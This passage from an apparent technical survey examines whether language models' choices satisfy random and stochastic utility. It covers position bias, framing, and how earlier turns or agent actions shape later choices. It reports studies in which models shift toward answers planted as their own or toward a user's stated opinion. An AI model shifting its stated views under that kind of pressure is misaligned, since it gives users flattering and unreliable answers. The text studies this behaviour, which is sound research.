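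DeepSeek V4 Flash's smaller distance does not necessarily mean that its preferences are more consistent. Choosing at random fits random utility, so adding random choices to a model's behaviour moves it towards the polytope. If a model answered at random half the time, its distance would fall by at least half. DeepSeek V4 Flash seems to have been the more variable of the two models. Sampling error on a menu depends on how often two queries give different answers, so the widths of the intervals provide an estimate of that rate. By this estimate, two queries with the same menu would disagree about 71% of the time for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 48% for GPT-6 Luna.

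### Could position bias explain the failures?

A pure position rule cannot explain the rejections. Because the order is randomised, a model that always takes the first item, or follows any other rule based only on position, passes the test. A model that follows a position rule some fixed share of the time and otherwise chooses by its rankings would also pass, since the average of two random utility models is another random utility model.

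The argument fails if the model relies on position more for some menus than for others. Suppose a model always chooses b when it sees only a and b, but chooses the first item from any list of ten. The probability of a is then 0 on {a, b} and 0.1 on a menu of ten, which violates regularity. So choosing by position on long lists could have contributed to the rejections. A tester can check for this by comparing how often the model chooses the item in each position at each menu size.

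### Adding an inferior option

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models in June 2026, seven with open weights and five proprietary ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each prompt asked the model to choose an investment portfolio and described each portfolio only by its expected return, from 2% to 18%, and its standard deviation, from 10% to 55%. For the open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster read the probabilities of the labels directly. For the proprietary ones, they used repeated answers, or the probabilities of the first token where the provider supplied them.

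They showed each menu of two portfolios twice, swapping the labels A and B the second time. If Δu is the log-odds of label A in the first version and Δu′ is the log-odds of label A in the mirrored version, the corrected gap between the portfolios is

Δz = ½(Δu − Δu′)

Any constant advantage for label A appears in both terms and cancels. If label A has an advantage of 2 and the better portfolio has an advantage of 0.5, the log-odds of A are 2.5 when A is the better portfolio and 1.5 when it is the worse one, so the model picks A 92% of the time in one version and 82% in the other. The corrected gap is 0.5, which recovers the preference for the better portfolio. But a user who saw only one version would usually get whichever portfolio was labeled A.

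The correction gives the same preferred portfolio as randomising the order, because a portfolio's corrected gap is positive exactly when its average share over the two versions is above one half.

| Property | Scores | Does random utility require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity: the model favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all twelve models | No |
| Transitivity: if it favours a over b and b over c, it favours a over c | 0.857 to 1.000 | No |
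| Symmetry: it splits its choices evenly between identical portfolios | 0.000 to 0.836 | No |
| Independence: an inferior third portfolio leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 | No, but a large change may violate regularity |

The paper's text gives 0.957 as the lowest transitivity score, but its table of results has 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

Perfect monotonicity suggests that the models understood the task, but it is not evidence for random utility, because a ranking can put a plainly worse portfolio first. The transitivity scores don't show whether the choices fit random utility either. Random utility allows majority cycles, such as the one produced by the three equally likely rankings in the first section, and it can fail even when majorities are transitive. Suppose a model takes a over b 90% of the time, b over c 90% of the time, and a over c 60% of the time.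 Under random utility, the rankings with a above b and b above c must have a total probability of at least 0.8, and all of them put a above c, so 60% is too low.

The symmetry scores concern frames, which here are the labels on two identical portfolios. The portfolios are the same option, so random utility doesn't predict which label a model will pick. A score of 0 means that the model always picks the same label, and nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. Buchanan and Foster point out that this bias has no economic consequence when the portfolios are identical. It could still decide the choice between two portfolios that are nearly equally good.

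Independence is the most relevant of the four. Gemma 4 31B's score of 0.122 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15, while Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.920 corresponds to a change of about 17%. Suppose that a and b are each chosen with probability 0.5, and adding the inferior portfolio c changes the odds to 15 to 1 in favour of a. Regularity does not allow a's probability to rise above 0.5, so b's would be at most about 0.03 and c's at least about 0.47. The model would choose c far more often than b, although b is better in both respects. It is much more likely that a's probability rose, violating regularity.

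However, the same change in the odds can barely affect the choices. If the odds start at 1,000 to 1 and become 15,000 to 1, the favourite's probability rises only from 0.9990 to 0.9999. This matters for comparing models, because some are much more decisive than others. In the utility function that Buchanan and Foster fitted, one unit is worth a percentage point of expected return. An extra unit changes the log-odds by 1.482 for Gemma 4 31B but by only 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the third portfolio shifted the comparison by roughly 1.8 of these units for Gemma and 4.1 for Llama, even though Llama had the best independence score.

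Buchanan and Foster suggest that position bias causes both the poor symmetry and the poor independence. The correlation between the two scores across their twelve models is only about 0.24, although they say the scores vary together strongly. Gemma 2 9B treats identical portfolios fairly evenly, with a symmetry score of 0.797, but scores 0.327 for independence. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scores 0.000 for symmetry and 0.802 for independence, so something other than a simple preference for one label seems to be involved.

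In *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, Upadhyay also found more violations with larger menus than with pairs. Four small open-weight models recommended films from the MovieLens-100K dataset. They violated transitivity in 5–13% of cases, independence of irrelevant alternatives in 30–59%, and Sen's α in 37–65%. Sen's α requires that an option chosen from a menu still be chosen when other options are removed.

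Sen's α is regularity for a chooser who always gives the same answer to the same menu. If a chooser's answers vary, a violation of α may be only weak evidence against random utility. Someone who chooses completely at random satisfies random utility, but after choosing x from a large menu, they will choose the other option from a pair containing x half the time. Violation rates like those Upadhyay found would count against random utility only if repeated queries showed that adding options to a menu made the models more likely to choose an option already on it.

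### Random utility on pairs

When every menu has two options, random utility reduces to a short list of inequalities. With up to five options, choice probabilities fit random utility if and only if every three options a, b and c satisfy

p(a, b) + p(b, c) − p(a, c) ≤ 1

where p(a, b) is the probability of taking a over b. The example with 90%, 90% and 60% fails this condition because the left side is 1.2.

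Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested these inequalities on ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. They used five sets of five gambles and offered every pair in both orders, with ten random seeds. They wrote each gamble in six formats, giving probabilities as fractions or percentages and prizes as plain numbers, with a dollar sign or with the word "dollars". They found substantial evidence against random utility in only ten of the 300 combinations of model, gamble set and format. All ten involved chat or instruct models, which their developer had trained further to hold conversations or follow instructions.

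Song and colleagues also tested weak stochastic transitivity, which failed once. The prompt's format seems to have mattered, since six of the 11 failures on the two tests occurred when the prompt used percentages and dollar signs, although the gambles were the same.

Random utility is a demanding standard on these menus, since only about 5% of all possible pairwise probabilities for five options satisfy it. But Song and colleagues combined the results from the two presentation orders before running the test. A model that always answered "Gamble 1" would therefore appear to choose each gamble half the time and pass easily. The base models, which had no further training, never failed, but some may have passed because their answers depended little on the gambles.

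### Do models have coherent values?

*Utility Engineering* is the best-known paper to claim that language models choose consistently. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility function to models' forced choices between pairs of outcomes, and concluded that the models had coherent preferences and that coherence increased with scale. Their statistical model gives each outcome a fixed score plus independent noise, so it assumes one underlying ranking.

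*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests that assumption on seven open-weight models and four tasks. The tasks were to pick the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person whom a runaway car should hit. In each task, the models compared every pair of 50 items, in both orders and with four wordings. In the car task, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

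The paper rejects a single noisy ranking as an explanation of the choices for nearly every model and task, and the violations remain significant when wording and order are fixed. A mixture of several rankings, each with its own noise, often fits better, so the results are evidence against the single utility function in *Utility Engineering* but not against random utility.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* interprets the mixture of rankings as a set of competing perspectives that the model absorbed from its training data. That is plausible for moral dilemmas, but questions about values do not always require more rankings than questions about facts. Describing OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations, which have a correct order, took the equivalent of 4.86 equally weighted rankings. Describing Gemma 4 31B's answers took only one for the moral dilemmas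 and about three for the jokes. Some of the mixtures may represent uncertainty or guessing.

Ajayi and colleagues tested *Utility Engineering*'s claim more directly. They applied their check on stronger and weaker versions of a statement to 100 of that paper's outcomes, comparing each with 30 other statements. The pass rate ranged from 10.1% to 80.1% across 16 model configurations and was highest for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Larger models did not consistently do better. GPT-5.4 Mini passed more often than the standard GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning.

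These failures can also violate random utility. Suppose a model always prefers A+, the stronger version, to A, and chooses A over B 70% of the time. Every ranking with A above B must also have A+ above B, so the model must choose A+ over B at least 70% of the time. On average, the models preferred the stronger version in 97.3% of direct comparisons, so if a model chooses A+ over B clearly less often than it chooses A over B, no mixture of rankings is likely to explain its choices.

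The test is strict because one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. On average, a curve that moved in only one direction explained about 93% of the variation in win rates, so the models' responses to the changes were mostly orderly. The failures were concentrated in certain subjects. With reasoning on, models passed 89% of the time for outcomes about life and species but only 39% for outcomes about personal freedom.

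In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) cites this work when calling the claim of emerging coherence contested. The paper reports no new experiment. Andrews argues that testers should replace selected checks with conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, so that if a model passes, no other check on those answers could show it to be irrational. Falmagne's theorem provides such conditions for random utility when the tester has data from every menu.

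One of the conditions Andrews proposes is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, which applies to choices of how much of several goods to buy at given prices. If a chooser buys one bundle when a second was affordable, the first is revealed preferred to the second. The axiom rules out any chain of these comparisons that returns to its first bundle, if that bundle cost less than the budget in the last comparison. Choices that satisfy the axiom fit some utility function, and choices that violate it fit no utility function in which more is better.

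According to Andrews, a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's average scores on a test of this kind were above 0.997 out of 1. The study used only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets, so the model had few chances to fail. The axiom also assumes a single utility function, so a model that sampled from two consistent rankings could violate it and still satisfy random utility.

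### Choosing and pricing

A model's apparent ranking can depend on the type of question. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often chose a gamble with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second gamble. Language models can show the same reversal when asked to choose in one session and to give selling prices in others. One explanation is that setting a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing gives more weight to the probabilities.

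Suppose a model chooses the safer of two gambles 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time. If one distribution over rankings produced both the choices and the prices, the two percentages would be the same. The choice data alone would not reveal the conflict, because random utility as defined here covers only choices from menus, and any choice probabilities for a single pair satisfy it. In a two-period test, asking for a choice first and a price later could make stable preferences seem to have changed.

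### Order, wording and context

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) measures how often 30 models gave the same answer when the short-term and long-term options swapped places. Some models did so less than 10% of the time, so their answers depended almost entirely on position. Changing the labels from a and b to x and y affected most models much less. The paper concludes that a model whose choice flips in this way is responding to surface form rather than expressing a preference.

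Once the order is random, a model that chooses by position picks each option about half the time, just as an indifferent model might. Indifference is common enough to make this a real problem. When *Mind the Gap* allowed neutral answers, Gemma-3-4B gave one in about 70% of cases. The tester can distinguish the two by looking at the choices for each order separately or by offering a neutral answer.

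Reasoning models seem to be much less sensitive to order. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, asked 20 models to choose between gambles and found that the models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, gave nearly the same answers in either order. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, often changed their answers when the order changed and were also more affected by requests to explain the choice. Ge and colleagues compared versions of the same open-weight models and traced the difference mainly to training in mathematical reasoning.

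They also found that conversational models were highly sensitive to whether the gambles were gains or losses, even more so than the 360 people who faced the same choices. Switching from gains to losses is not a change of frame in the sense used here, because winning $100 and losing $100 are different outcomes. Random utility therefore allows any relationship between the two sets of choices.

Rewording questions can change a model's overall score a lot even when it changes each answer only a little, because small changes can add up across many answers. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares answers to 62 questions from the Political Compass test before and after paraphrasing. The average answers to the two versions had a correlation of at least 0.92 in each language tested (English, Spanish and French). But GPT-3.5's economic score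 shifted by 2.125 points between languages with the official wording, and by only −0.031 with the paraphrased wording.

Deployment context may affect a model's answers more than the exact wording of the prompt. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tested models' judgements about countries in several deployment contexts. Changing the context had a significant effect in 37% of the decision-level comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing. The context effects also appeared with the alternative wording. A preference found with one system prompt may therefore not hold for the same model in another product.

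### When a frame makes a different option

If a model chooses differently when only the frame changes, the tester can treat this as an inconsistency or count the two framed versions as different options. Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, study frames that apply to individual options, such as a "best-seller" label. The available options stay the same, and only the set F of labelled options varies. The chooser gives an option x the utility

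- u(x) if x has no label
- u(x) + v(x) if x has the label

and takes the option with the highest utility. The label can help an option but never hurt it, so v(x) is at least zero. Frame-dependent random utility holds when a single probability distribution over choosers of this kind reproduces the choice probabilities for every F.

The model in effect treats "x with the label" and "x without the label" as two options, with the labelled version ranked at least as high. We could apply it to position by treating first place in the list as the label. Suppose a language model chooses a over b with probability 0.9 when a comes first and 0.3 when b comes first. An ordinary stochastic choice function allows only one probability of choosing a from {a, b}, so it cannot describe both results. The frame-dependent model can describe them by having the chooser take a in either order with probability 0.3,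 b in either order with probability 0.1, and whichever comes first with probability 0.6.

A model that always takes the first option also fits, because v can be large enough for the label alone to determine the choice. A good fit therefore does not show that the options themselves affect the choice. But the theory rules out some patterns, as Cheung and Masatlioglu show with an example in which option a never has the label.

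| Labelled options | Probability of choosing a |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| b only | 0.45 |
| c only | 0.45 |
| b and c | 0.10 |

These numbers look reasonable, since a loses support as its rivals gain labels. Labelling b alone costs a 0.25, and so does labelling c alone. Now consider a chooser who takes a when there are no labels but leaves it when both b and c have them. That chooser must switch to b or c, and would also have switched if only that option had been labelled. So labelling both can cost a at most 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, but in the table it costs 0.60. The alternating sum picks up the difference:

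0.70 − 0.45 − 0.45 + 0.10 = −0.10

Cheung and Masatlioglu prove that, with data for every set of labelled options, frame-dependent random utility holds if and only if two groups of alternating sums are non-negative. The first group is the Block-Marschak sums for labelled options, calculated over larger and larger labelled sets instead of menus. The second is similar sums for unlabelled options, like the one above.

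Whether to count a frame as part of the option depends on what the tester wants to know. A "best-seller" label gives information about a watch, so a sensible buyer might prefer the same watch with the label. An option's letter, or its place in a randomly ordered list, gives no such information. If the tester counts position as part of the option, a model that ignores the watches can pass as a consistent chooser. To learn about preferences between watches, it is better to treat the watch alone as the option, randomise the order, and report how much the order changes the choices.

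Some changes of presentation are harder to classify. Ge and colleagues described some gambles by their probabilities and others by a list of past payoffs. In their example, a gamble with a 70% chance of $100 might have paid $100 in 15 of 20 past trials. A model given only the history has slightly different information, so it could reasonably make a different choice.

Paraphrases and deployment contexts affect the whole prompt. Counting every option as new in each context would remove all of random utility's restrictions across contexts. It is more informative to test random utility within each context and then compare choice probabilities on the same menus. For paraphrases, Andrews recommends testing responses to several descriptions of the same problem together, so that inconsistencies between them count as violations. This is stricter than averaging over the wordings, which can hide the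 inconsistencies.

### What the static results imply for two periods

All of these tests are static, but failing one can be enough to rule out stochastic utility. Stochastic utility requires random utility in each period, so it fails if the first-period choices do not fit random utility, whatever the model chooses in the second period.

If the first period of a two-period test used the 8,807 watch menus and the same prompt, and GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash behaved as they did for Chang and colleagues, neither model could satisfy stochastic utility. But the rejection of static random utility covers all 18 watches together, and the choices from a particular set of three might still fit random utility. A tester using the 28-cell design should therefore check regularity on its first-period menus before interpreting a failure as evidence about how the two periods are related.

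If the first choices don't fit random utility, the rest of the two-period data is still useful. Marginal consistency concerns the overall probabilities of second-period choices, and it can hold or fail whether or not the first choices fit. Comparing runs that begin with {a} to runs that begin with {b} would still show whether the first period affected the second.

Static results predict choices in the second period of a conversation less reliably, because the prompt then includes the first menu and the model's reply. Song and colleagues kept each trial separate so that no choice could influence another. They suggest using newer models' longer context windows to study choices across a history, which could show whether preferences shift as a model processes more information.

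## When the first choice changes the second preference

When a model makes its second choice in a conversation, its first answer is still in the prompt. That answer may help predict the second choice because it reveals which ranking the model drew, as a person's 2016 vote reveals a lasting political preference. But the answer may also change the ranking the model draws next, as a habit changes what a person prefers. Stochastic utility allows the first answer to reveal the model's ranking but assumes that it doesn't change later ones.

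Turansick's consumption-dependent random utility model allows both. A first ranking R occurs with probability ν(R), and the chooser takes the best available option s. A transition function T then gives the probability T(R′ | s, R) of each second ranking R′, which can depend on both the choice and the first ranking. The joint probability of the two choices is

p(s, A; t, B) = Σ ν(R) × T(R′ | s, R), summed over all R that put s at the top of A and all R′ that put t at the top of B.

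If T ignores s, this is stochastic utility. If T ignores R, only the first choice matters, which is pure consumption dependence.

Turansick gives an example of each. In one population, half the people live where it always rains and always prefer a rain coat, while the other half live where it never rains and always prefer a T-shirt. In another, people are equally likely to start with either garment and then prefer whatever they chose last time. The two populations behave identically when offered both garments twice. Offering only rain coats the first time and both garments the second would distinguish them, because half of the first population would choose a T-shirt the second time and nobody in the second population would.

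### Two axioms, and half of marginality

Turansick proves that choices fit the consumption-dependent model if and only if they satisfy two axioms. Complete monotonicity requires every joint Block-Marschak sum to be non-negative. Marginality requires the first-period choice probabilities not to depend on the second menu.

This is only half of the marginality condition that stochastic utility implies. The model does not require the other half, marginal consistency, so the overall probabilities of second-period choices may depend on the first menu. The required half holds automatically when the tester records the first choice before offering the second menu, so only the joint sums need to be checked.

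Unlike Li's two conditions, these axioms are sufficient for any number of options. The proof starts with any distribution over first rankings that fits the first-period choices. For a ranking R and a choice s, let D be the set containing s and everything R places below it. Dividing the joint sums for s and D by the ordinary sum for s and D gives the Block-Marschak sums of a second-period choice function. By Falmagne's theorem, some distribution over rankings fits that function, and we can use it as T(· | s, R). Because T may differ for each s, the distributions for one first ranking need not agree with each other. Stochastic utility requires them to agree, so it cannot fit the counterexample with four menu pairs, but the consumption-dependent model can.

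It also fits the example whose second-period totals are 0.54 and 0.62. The three first rankings stay the same, and the second ranking puts x over y with probability 0.7 if the chooser took a and 0.3 if the chooser took b or c, whatever the first ranking was. The totals differ because the chooser takes a more often from {a, c} than from {a, b}.

### Choice set independence

That example also satisfies choice set independence, which requires that the second-period probabilities after a given first choice not depend on the first-period menu. Turansick proves that the two axioms and this condition together characterise pure consumption dependence.

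If only the first choice affects the second preference, the rejected options should make no difference. The earlier example that fits stochastic utility violates this condition, called choice set independence, because x has probability 0.7 after a is chosen from {a, b} but 0.6 after a is chosen from {a, c}.

If the design includes first menus with only one option, history-dependent data cannot fit both stochastic utility and pure consumption dependence. Under stochastic utility, any effect of the first choice must vary with the first menu, which pure consumption dependence rules out.

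### Options seen but not chosen

In the consumption-dependent model, the first menu can affect the second ranking only through what the person chose from it. This rules out what psychologists call mere exposure, where an option affects later choices just by having been on the menu. In Turansick's example, people resist cake the first time they see it but give in the second time. Their choices violate joint supermodularity because adding cake to the second menu doesn't change the probability that they choose a healthy option if the first menu had no cake, but reduces it to zero if the first menu did.

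The test can miss smaller exposure effects. Suppose a model takes a from {a, b} with probability 0.50 and then takes x 60% of the time, for a joint probability of 0.30. Adding c to the first menu lowers the probability of a to 0.45. Complete monotonicity allows the joint probability of a and x to fall by anything from 0 to 0.05, so the share of x after a can be anywhere from 56% to 67%. Seeing c could shift the share within that range without violating the axiom. If adding c left the probability of a at 0.50, the share would have to stay at exactly 60%.

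### Short-sighted and forward-looking choosers

So far, the chooser has made the first choice without thinking about the second. A forward-looking chooser instead ranks pairs of choices. Suppose it prefers to get a and b once each, ideally a first. Offered {a, b} twice, it takes a and then b. But if it knows the second menu will contain only a, it takes b first. Its first choice depends on the second menu, so marginality fails.

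Turansick proves that this is the only way to tell the two kinds of chooser apart. If a forward-looking chooser's first choices do not depend on the second menu, some short-sighted chooser with consumption dependence would produce the same data. In the 28-cell design, the model has not seen the second menu when it makes its first choice, so the data cannot show whether it plans ahead. To find out, a tester would have to announce the second menu in advance and check whether this changed the first choice.

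### Pooling the turns of one conversation

Consumption dependence also causes problems for a static test that asks the same question many times in one conversation. Suppose that after choosing a or b, a model is equally likely to draw the ranking a > c > b or c > b > a, and after choosing c it always draws a > c > b. If the tester keeps offering {a, b}, the model chooses a half the time. If the tester keeps offering {a, b, c}, the model chooses c half the time after a and always chooses a after c, so a's long-run share is 2/3. Adding c raises a's share, which violates regularity, even though the model always chooses the highest-ranked option available.

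*Random Utility, Repeated Choice, and Consumption Dependence* (Turansick, 2023) examines when it is safe to pool choices across periods. If the next ranking depends only on the previous ranking, the long-run distribution of rankings is the same for every menu, and the pooled choices fit random utility. If the next ranking depends only on the previous choice and there are at least three options, the distribution is the same for every menu only when the previous choice has no effect. A static test should therefore use a fresh session for each query.

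### What one turn passes to the next

A person's ranking can persist without being written down. When a language model with fixed weights answers without a reasoning trace, the draw that produced its first answer leaves only the text of that answer, so any history dependence must come from the model processing that text.

The model's choices could still satisfy stochastic utility. The model learned to continue text by many writers, and it may treat an earlier answer as evidence about the kind of speaker it is continuing. If it did this perfectly, its choices could fit a joint distribution over rankings even though no ranking had persisted from the first choice to the second.

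An answer the experimenter inserts has the same effect as an identical answer from the model, as long as the rest of the prompt is the same. A tester can therefore insert rare first choices instead of waiting for them, but must still estimate the probabilities of first choices from those the model actually makes. The two kinds of answer may not be equivalent when the model's earlier reasoning is retained along with its answer. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) reattached GPT-6 Astra's encrypted reasoning record every time they replayed one of its answers.

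### Do models stick to earlier answers?

Models often repeat an earlier answer when the prompt shows it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to pick a city's correct latitude from two options, then asked for a final answer. The second prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx", and could include advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was shown and 32.5% when it was hidden. Opposing advice raised these figures to 39.2% and 85.0%.

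Simple copying does not explain the result. In an easier task, choosing the even number from a pair, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the model's answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its own visible answer only 8.8% of the time. Seeing an answer in the prompt also does not seem to be enough to make the model keep it. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another model, showing that answer did not significantly affect how often the model changed answers (33.2% when shown, 31.3% when hidden).

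Answers to questions about values are closer to preferences than answers to questions about latitude. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 56 controversial claims. With no earlier answer in the conversation, the models departed from their usual stance less than 5% of the time. This rose to 28% when the conversation contained the opposite stance as the model's own earlier reply, and to 18% when the user supported that opposite stance.

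Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, used 78 moral dilemmas with answers on a seven-point scale. They told each model that it, the user or another AI had previously given an answer that the model did not prefer. They counted the model as adopting that answer if the model then gave it a higher probability than its original favourite. GPT-4o adopted 91% of the answers attributed to itself, 44% of those attributed to the user and 17% of those attributed to another AI. Newer models were much less susceptible. Five of them adopted between 12% and 42% of the answers attributed to themselves, though all five still adopted these more often than answers attributed to another AI, by 5 to 27 percentage points.

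The position was the same in each case, so the gap between "your answer" and another AI's answer is evidence that a record of having chosen has an effect beyond exposure to the position. Wang and Koch also argue that adopted positions last. After a counterargument, between 26% and 47% of them survived in seven of the eight models, and 86% in Qwen-2.5. But the counterargument came in a separate call that repeated the false claim about the earlier answer, so the model may have been responding to that claim again rather than defending a position it had adopted.

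Huang and Zhang measured how much a visible earlier answer discourages a model from switching sides. They compared how often models switched on moral questions with how often they would switch if each second answer were a fresh draw. When they planted a bare verdict for the side a model usually rejected, the model switched 0.53 times as often as expected. When the verdict came with a written rationale, the ratio was about 0.4. So a model that favours one side 80% of the time might return to it only about 42% of the time after a bare verdict for the other side. The earlier answer makes the model more likely to repeat it, but the model's usual preference still has a large effect.

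The wording between the two choices can also affect the second choice. GPT-5 mini's reversal rate rose 38.1 percentage points when the user expressed a fairly confident opposing opinion, but only 4.7 points when the user made a mild challenge without stating an opinion. In a two-period test, the message that introduces the second menu should therefore not comment on the first choice.

These experiments mostly repeated the same question. A high repeat rate does not by itself violate stochastic utility, because a chooser with one lasting ranking would also repeat its answers. The inserted answers are more revealing because they show that text can change what a model chooses. If being forced to choose a has a similar effect, marginal consistency will fail when the tester compares {a} with {b}.

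### Separating choice from exposure

Some evidence suggests that forced choices do have such an effect. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, then rate him. In 900 runs, they either told the model which essay to write or told it that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful. Compared with ratings after control essays on an unrelated subject, the ratings moved towards the essay's position in both conditions. The shift after an ordered essay was about three-quarters as large as the shift after a "chosen" one.

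Lehr and colleagues interpret the difference as an analogue of the human need for consistency. However, their study closely follows a classic psychology experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) points out that simple replications of such experiments are hard to interpret because models have been trained on detailed descriptions of them, including the expected results. A test with unfamiliar options and plain menus would be less open to this objection.

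Four controls help a tester find out what causes carry-over.

| Control | What the model sees before the second menu | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared context | Nothing | Choices with no history |
| Menu without a choice | The first menu, with no answer | The effect of seeing the options |
| Forced first choice | The first menu and an instruction to take a particular option | The effect of taking an option when this reveals no preference |
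| Inserted answer | The first menu and an answer written by the experimenter | The effect of an apparently free choice |

Suppose the model chooses x with probability 0.50 when its context is cleared and 0.60 after it has seen the menu {a, b} without choosing. With an inserted answer, the probability is 0.75 if that answer is a and 0.45 if it is b. Seeing the menu then raises the probability by 0.10, and the inserted answer moves it from there by 0.15, up for a and down for b.

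The forced choice is the most useful control for distinguishing the theories. The program should show at least two options and randomly assign one for the model to take, so that the menu is the same whichever option is assigned. Under stochastic utility, the second-period probabilities should then depend on neither the menu nor the assigned option. If taking an option changes the next ranking, they should depend on the assigned option but not on the rest of the menu. If they differ between assigning a from {a, b} and assigning a from {a, c}, that would point to an effect of seeing the other option. An inserted answer cannot isolate this effect, because it looks like a free choice and the model may infer preferences from the options it apparently rejected.

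To show a menu without a choice, the tester can delete the model's reply and keep the user's message. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) compares full conversations with versions that omit the model's replies, and finds that earlier content contaminated about 14% of turns. A missing reply could also affect the model, so a neutral placeholder, like the "xx" in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, is worth trying too.

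Shuffling and relabelling the options does not replace clearing the context, because carry-over can follow an option's content rather than its letter. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026), the earlier conversation contained arguments for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. When the options were given new letters, the model still chose that answer 54.8% of the time on one dataset and 59.8% on another, but it chose that answer's old letter at about the rate expected by chance.

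Telling the model to ignore its history is also unreliable. Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o not to base its ratings on the essay, and the ratings still shifted. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small models that repeat failed software commands. When the models were told not to repeat them, the estimated change in the repeat rate was −17 percentage points, with an interval from −44 to +12, so the effect is unclear. Deleting the failed step restored exactly the prompt that had produced it. This is a drawback for an agent that needs to try something new, but it is useful to a tester because clearing the context makes the second choice a fresh draw.

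## When the model's own outputs shape later menus

A first choice can also affect the second by changing which options are available, even if the model's rankings stay the same. A coding agent that opens one file can edit the functions in that file but not those in files it left closed. A purchasing agent that contacts one supplier can order only what that supplier stocks. In both cases the agent's actions help select the second menu, whereas in the 28-cell design a program assigns it.

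Marginal consistency compares overall probabilities, and the overall probability of taking x from {x, y} is a sum with one term for each first choice. The tester therefore needs to know how often the agent takes x from {x, y} after every first choice, including choices that rarely or never lead to that menu. The menu must also be unrelated to the agent's hidden ranking once the first choice is known, or even the terms in the log will be biased. Exogenous menu selection meets both requirements.

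### A selection effect that looks like a violation

Suppose the first-period options a, b and c are suppliers and the second-period options x and y are products. The agent follows the earlier distribution over pairs of rankings that satisfies stochastic utility. It takes a from {a, b} with probability 0.6 and from {a, c} with probability 0.8, and it prefers x to y with overall probability 0.54.

If only supplier a stocks both products, the log contains choices from {x, y} only for runs where the agent chose a. The share of x in those runs is 0.70 when the first menu was {a, b} and 0.60 when it was {a, c}. Both figures are correct as probabilities conditional on choosing a, but a tester who mistook them for overall shares would conclude that marginal consistency fails.

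The same selection can hide a real violation. In the earlier example that fails marginal consistency, the agent takes x with probability 0.7 after a and 0.3 after anything else.

| Agent | When {x, y} appears | Share of x, first menu {a, b} | Share of x, first menu {a, c} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies stochastic utility | After every choice | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Satisfies stochastic utility | Only after a | 0.70 | 0.60 |
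| Violates it | After every choice | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Violates it | Only after a | 0.70 | 0.70 |

When {x, y} appears only after a, the simple comparison gives the wrong verdict on both agents. A better analysis of the same log still would not show that the second agent violates random utility, because a joint distribution fits all the logged choices. To fit them, the distribution must have the agent prefer x 70% of the time when its ranking is b > a > c, which has probability 0.2. The agent would then choose b from {a, b} followed by x in at least 14% of runs if {x, y} were also offered after b. The true figure is 12%, but it cannot be found from this log because {x, y} never appears after b.

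The log still gives a range for the overall probability of x. With {a, b} as the first menu, the first agent takes a and then x in 42% of runs. It takes b in another 40%, and in those runs it might or might not have chosen x, so the probability is between 0.42 and 0.82. With {a, c} as the first menu, it is between 0.48 and 0.68. The two ranges overlap, so the data do not contradict marginal consistency.

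Some restrictions remain testable if the first menu and choice alone determine the second menu. For example, adding a supplier to the first menu cannot raise the joint probability of a and then x. The tester can still search for μ with the linear system described earlier, leaving out the equations for combinations that never occur.

### Weighting by the chance of each menu

Now suppose supplier a has both products in stock 90% of the time and supplier b 10% of the time, whatever the agent would go on to choose.

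| First choice from {a, b} | Probability | {x, y} follows | Runs that reach {x, y} | Runs that reach {x, y} and take x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.378 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.012 |

The raw share of x is 0.390/0.580, or about 0.67. To correct it, the tester divides each group by the probability that {x, y} followed that choice:

0.378/0.9 + 0.012/0.1 = 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54

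If the first menu is {a, c} and c also has both products 10% of the time, the raw share is about 0.59 and the weighted share is again 0.54. The method works because the runs that reach {x, y} after b are a random sample of all the runs that take b, with each one representing ten.

If {x, y} never follows b, there are no such runs to weight. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, describe the same limit for agent logs in general. If an agent never takes a particular action in a particular situation, its log cannot be used to identify what would happen there without further assumptions, and collecting more data in the same way does not help.

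### When the log leaves out what decided the menu

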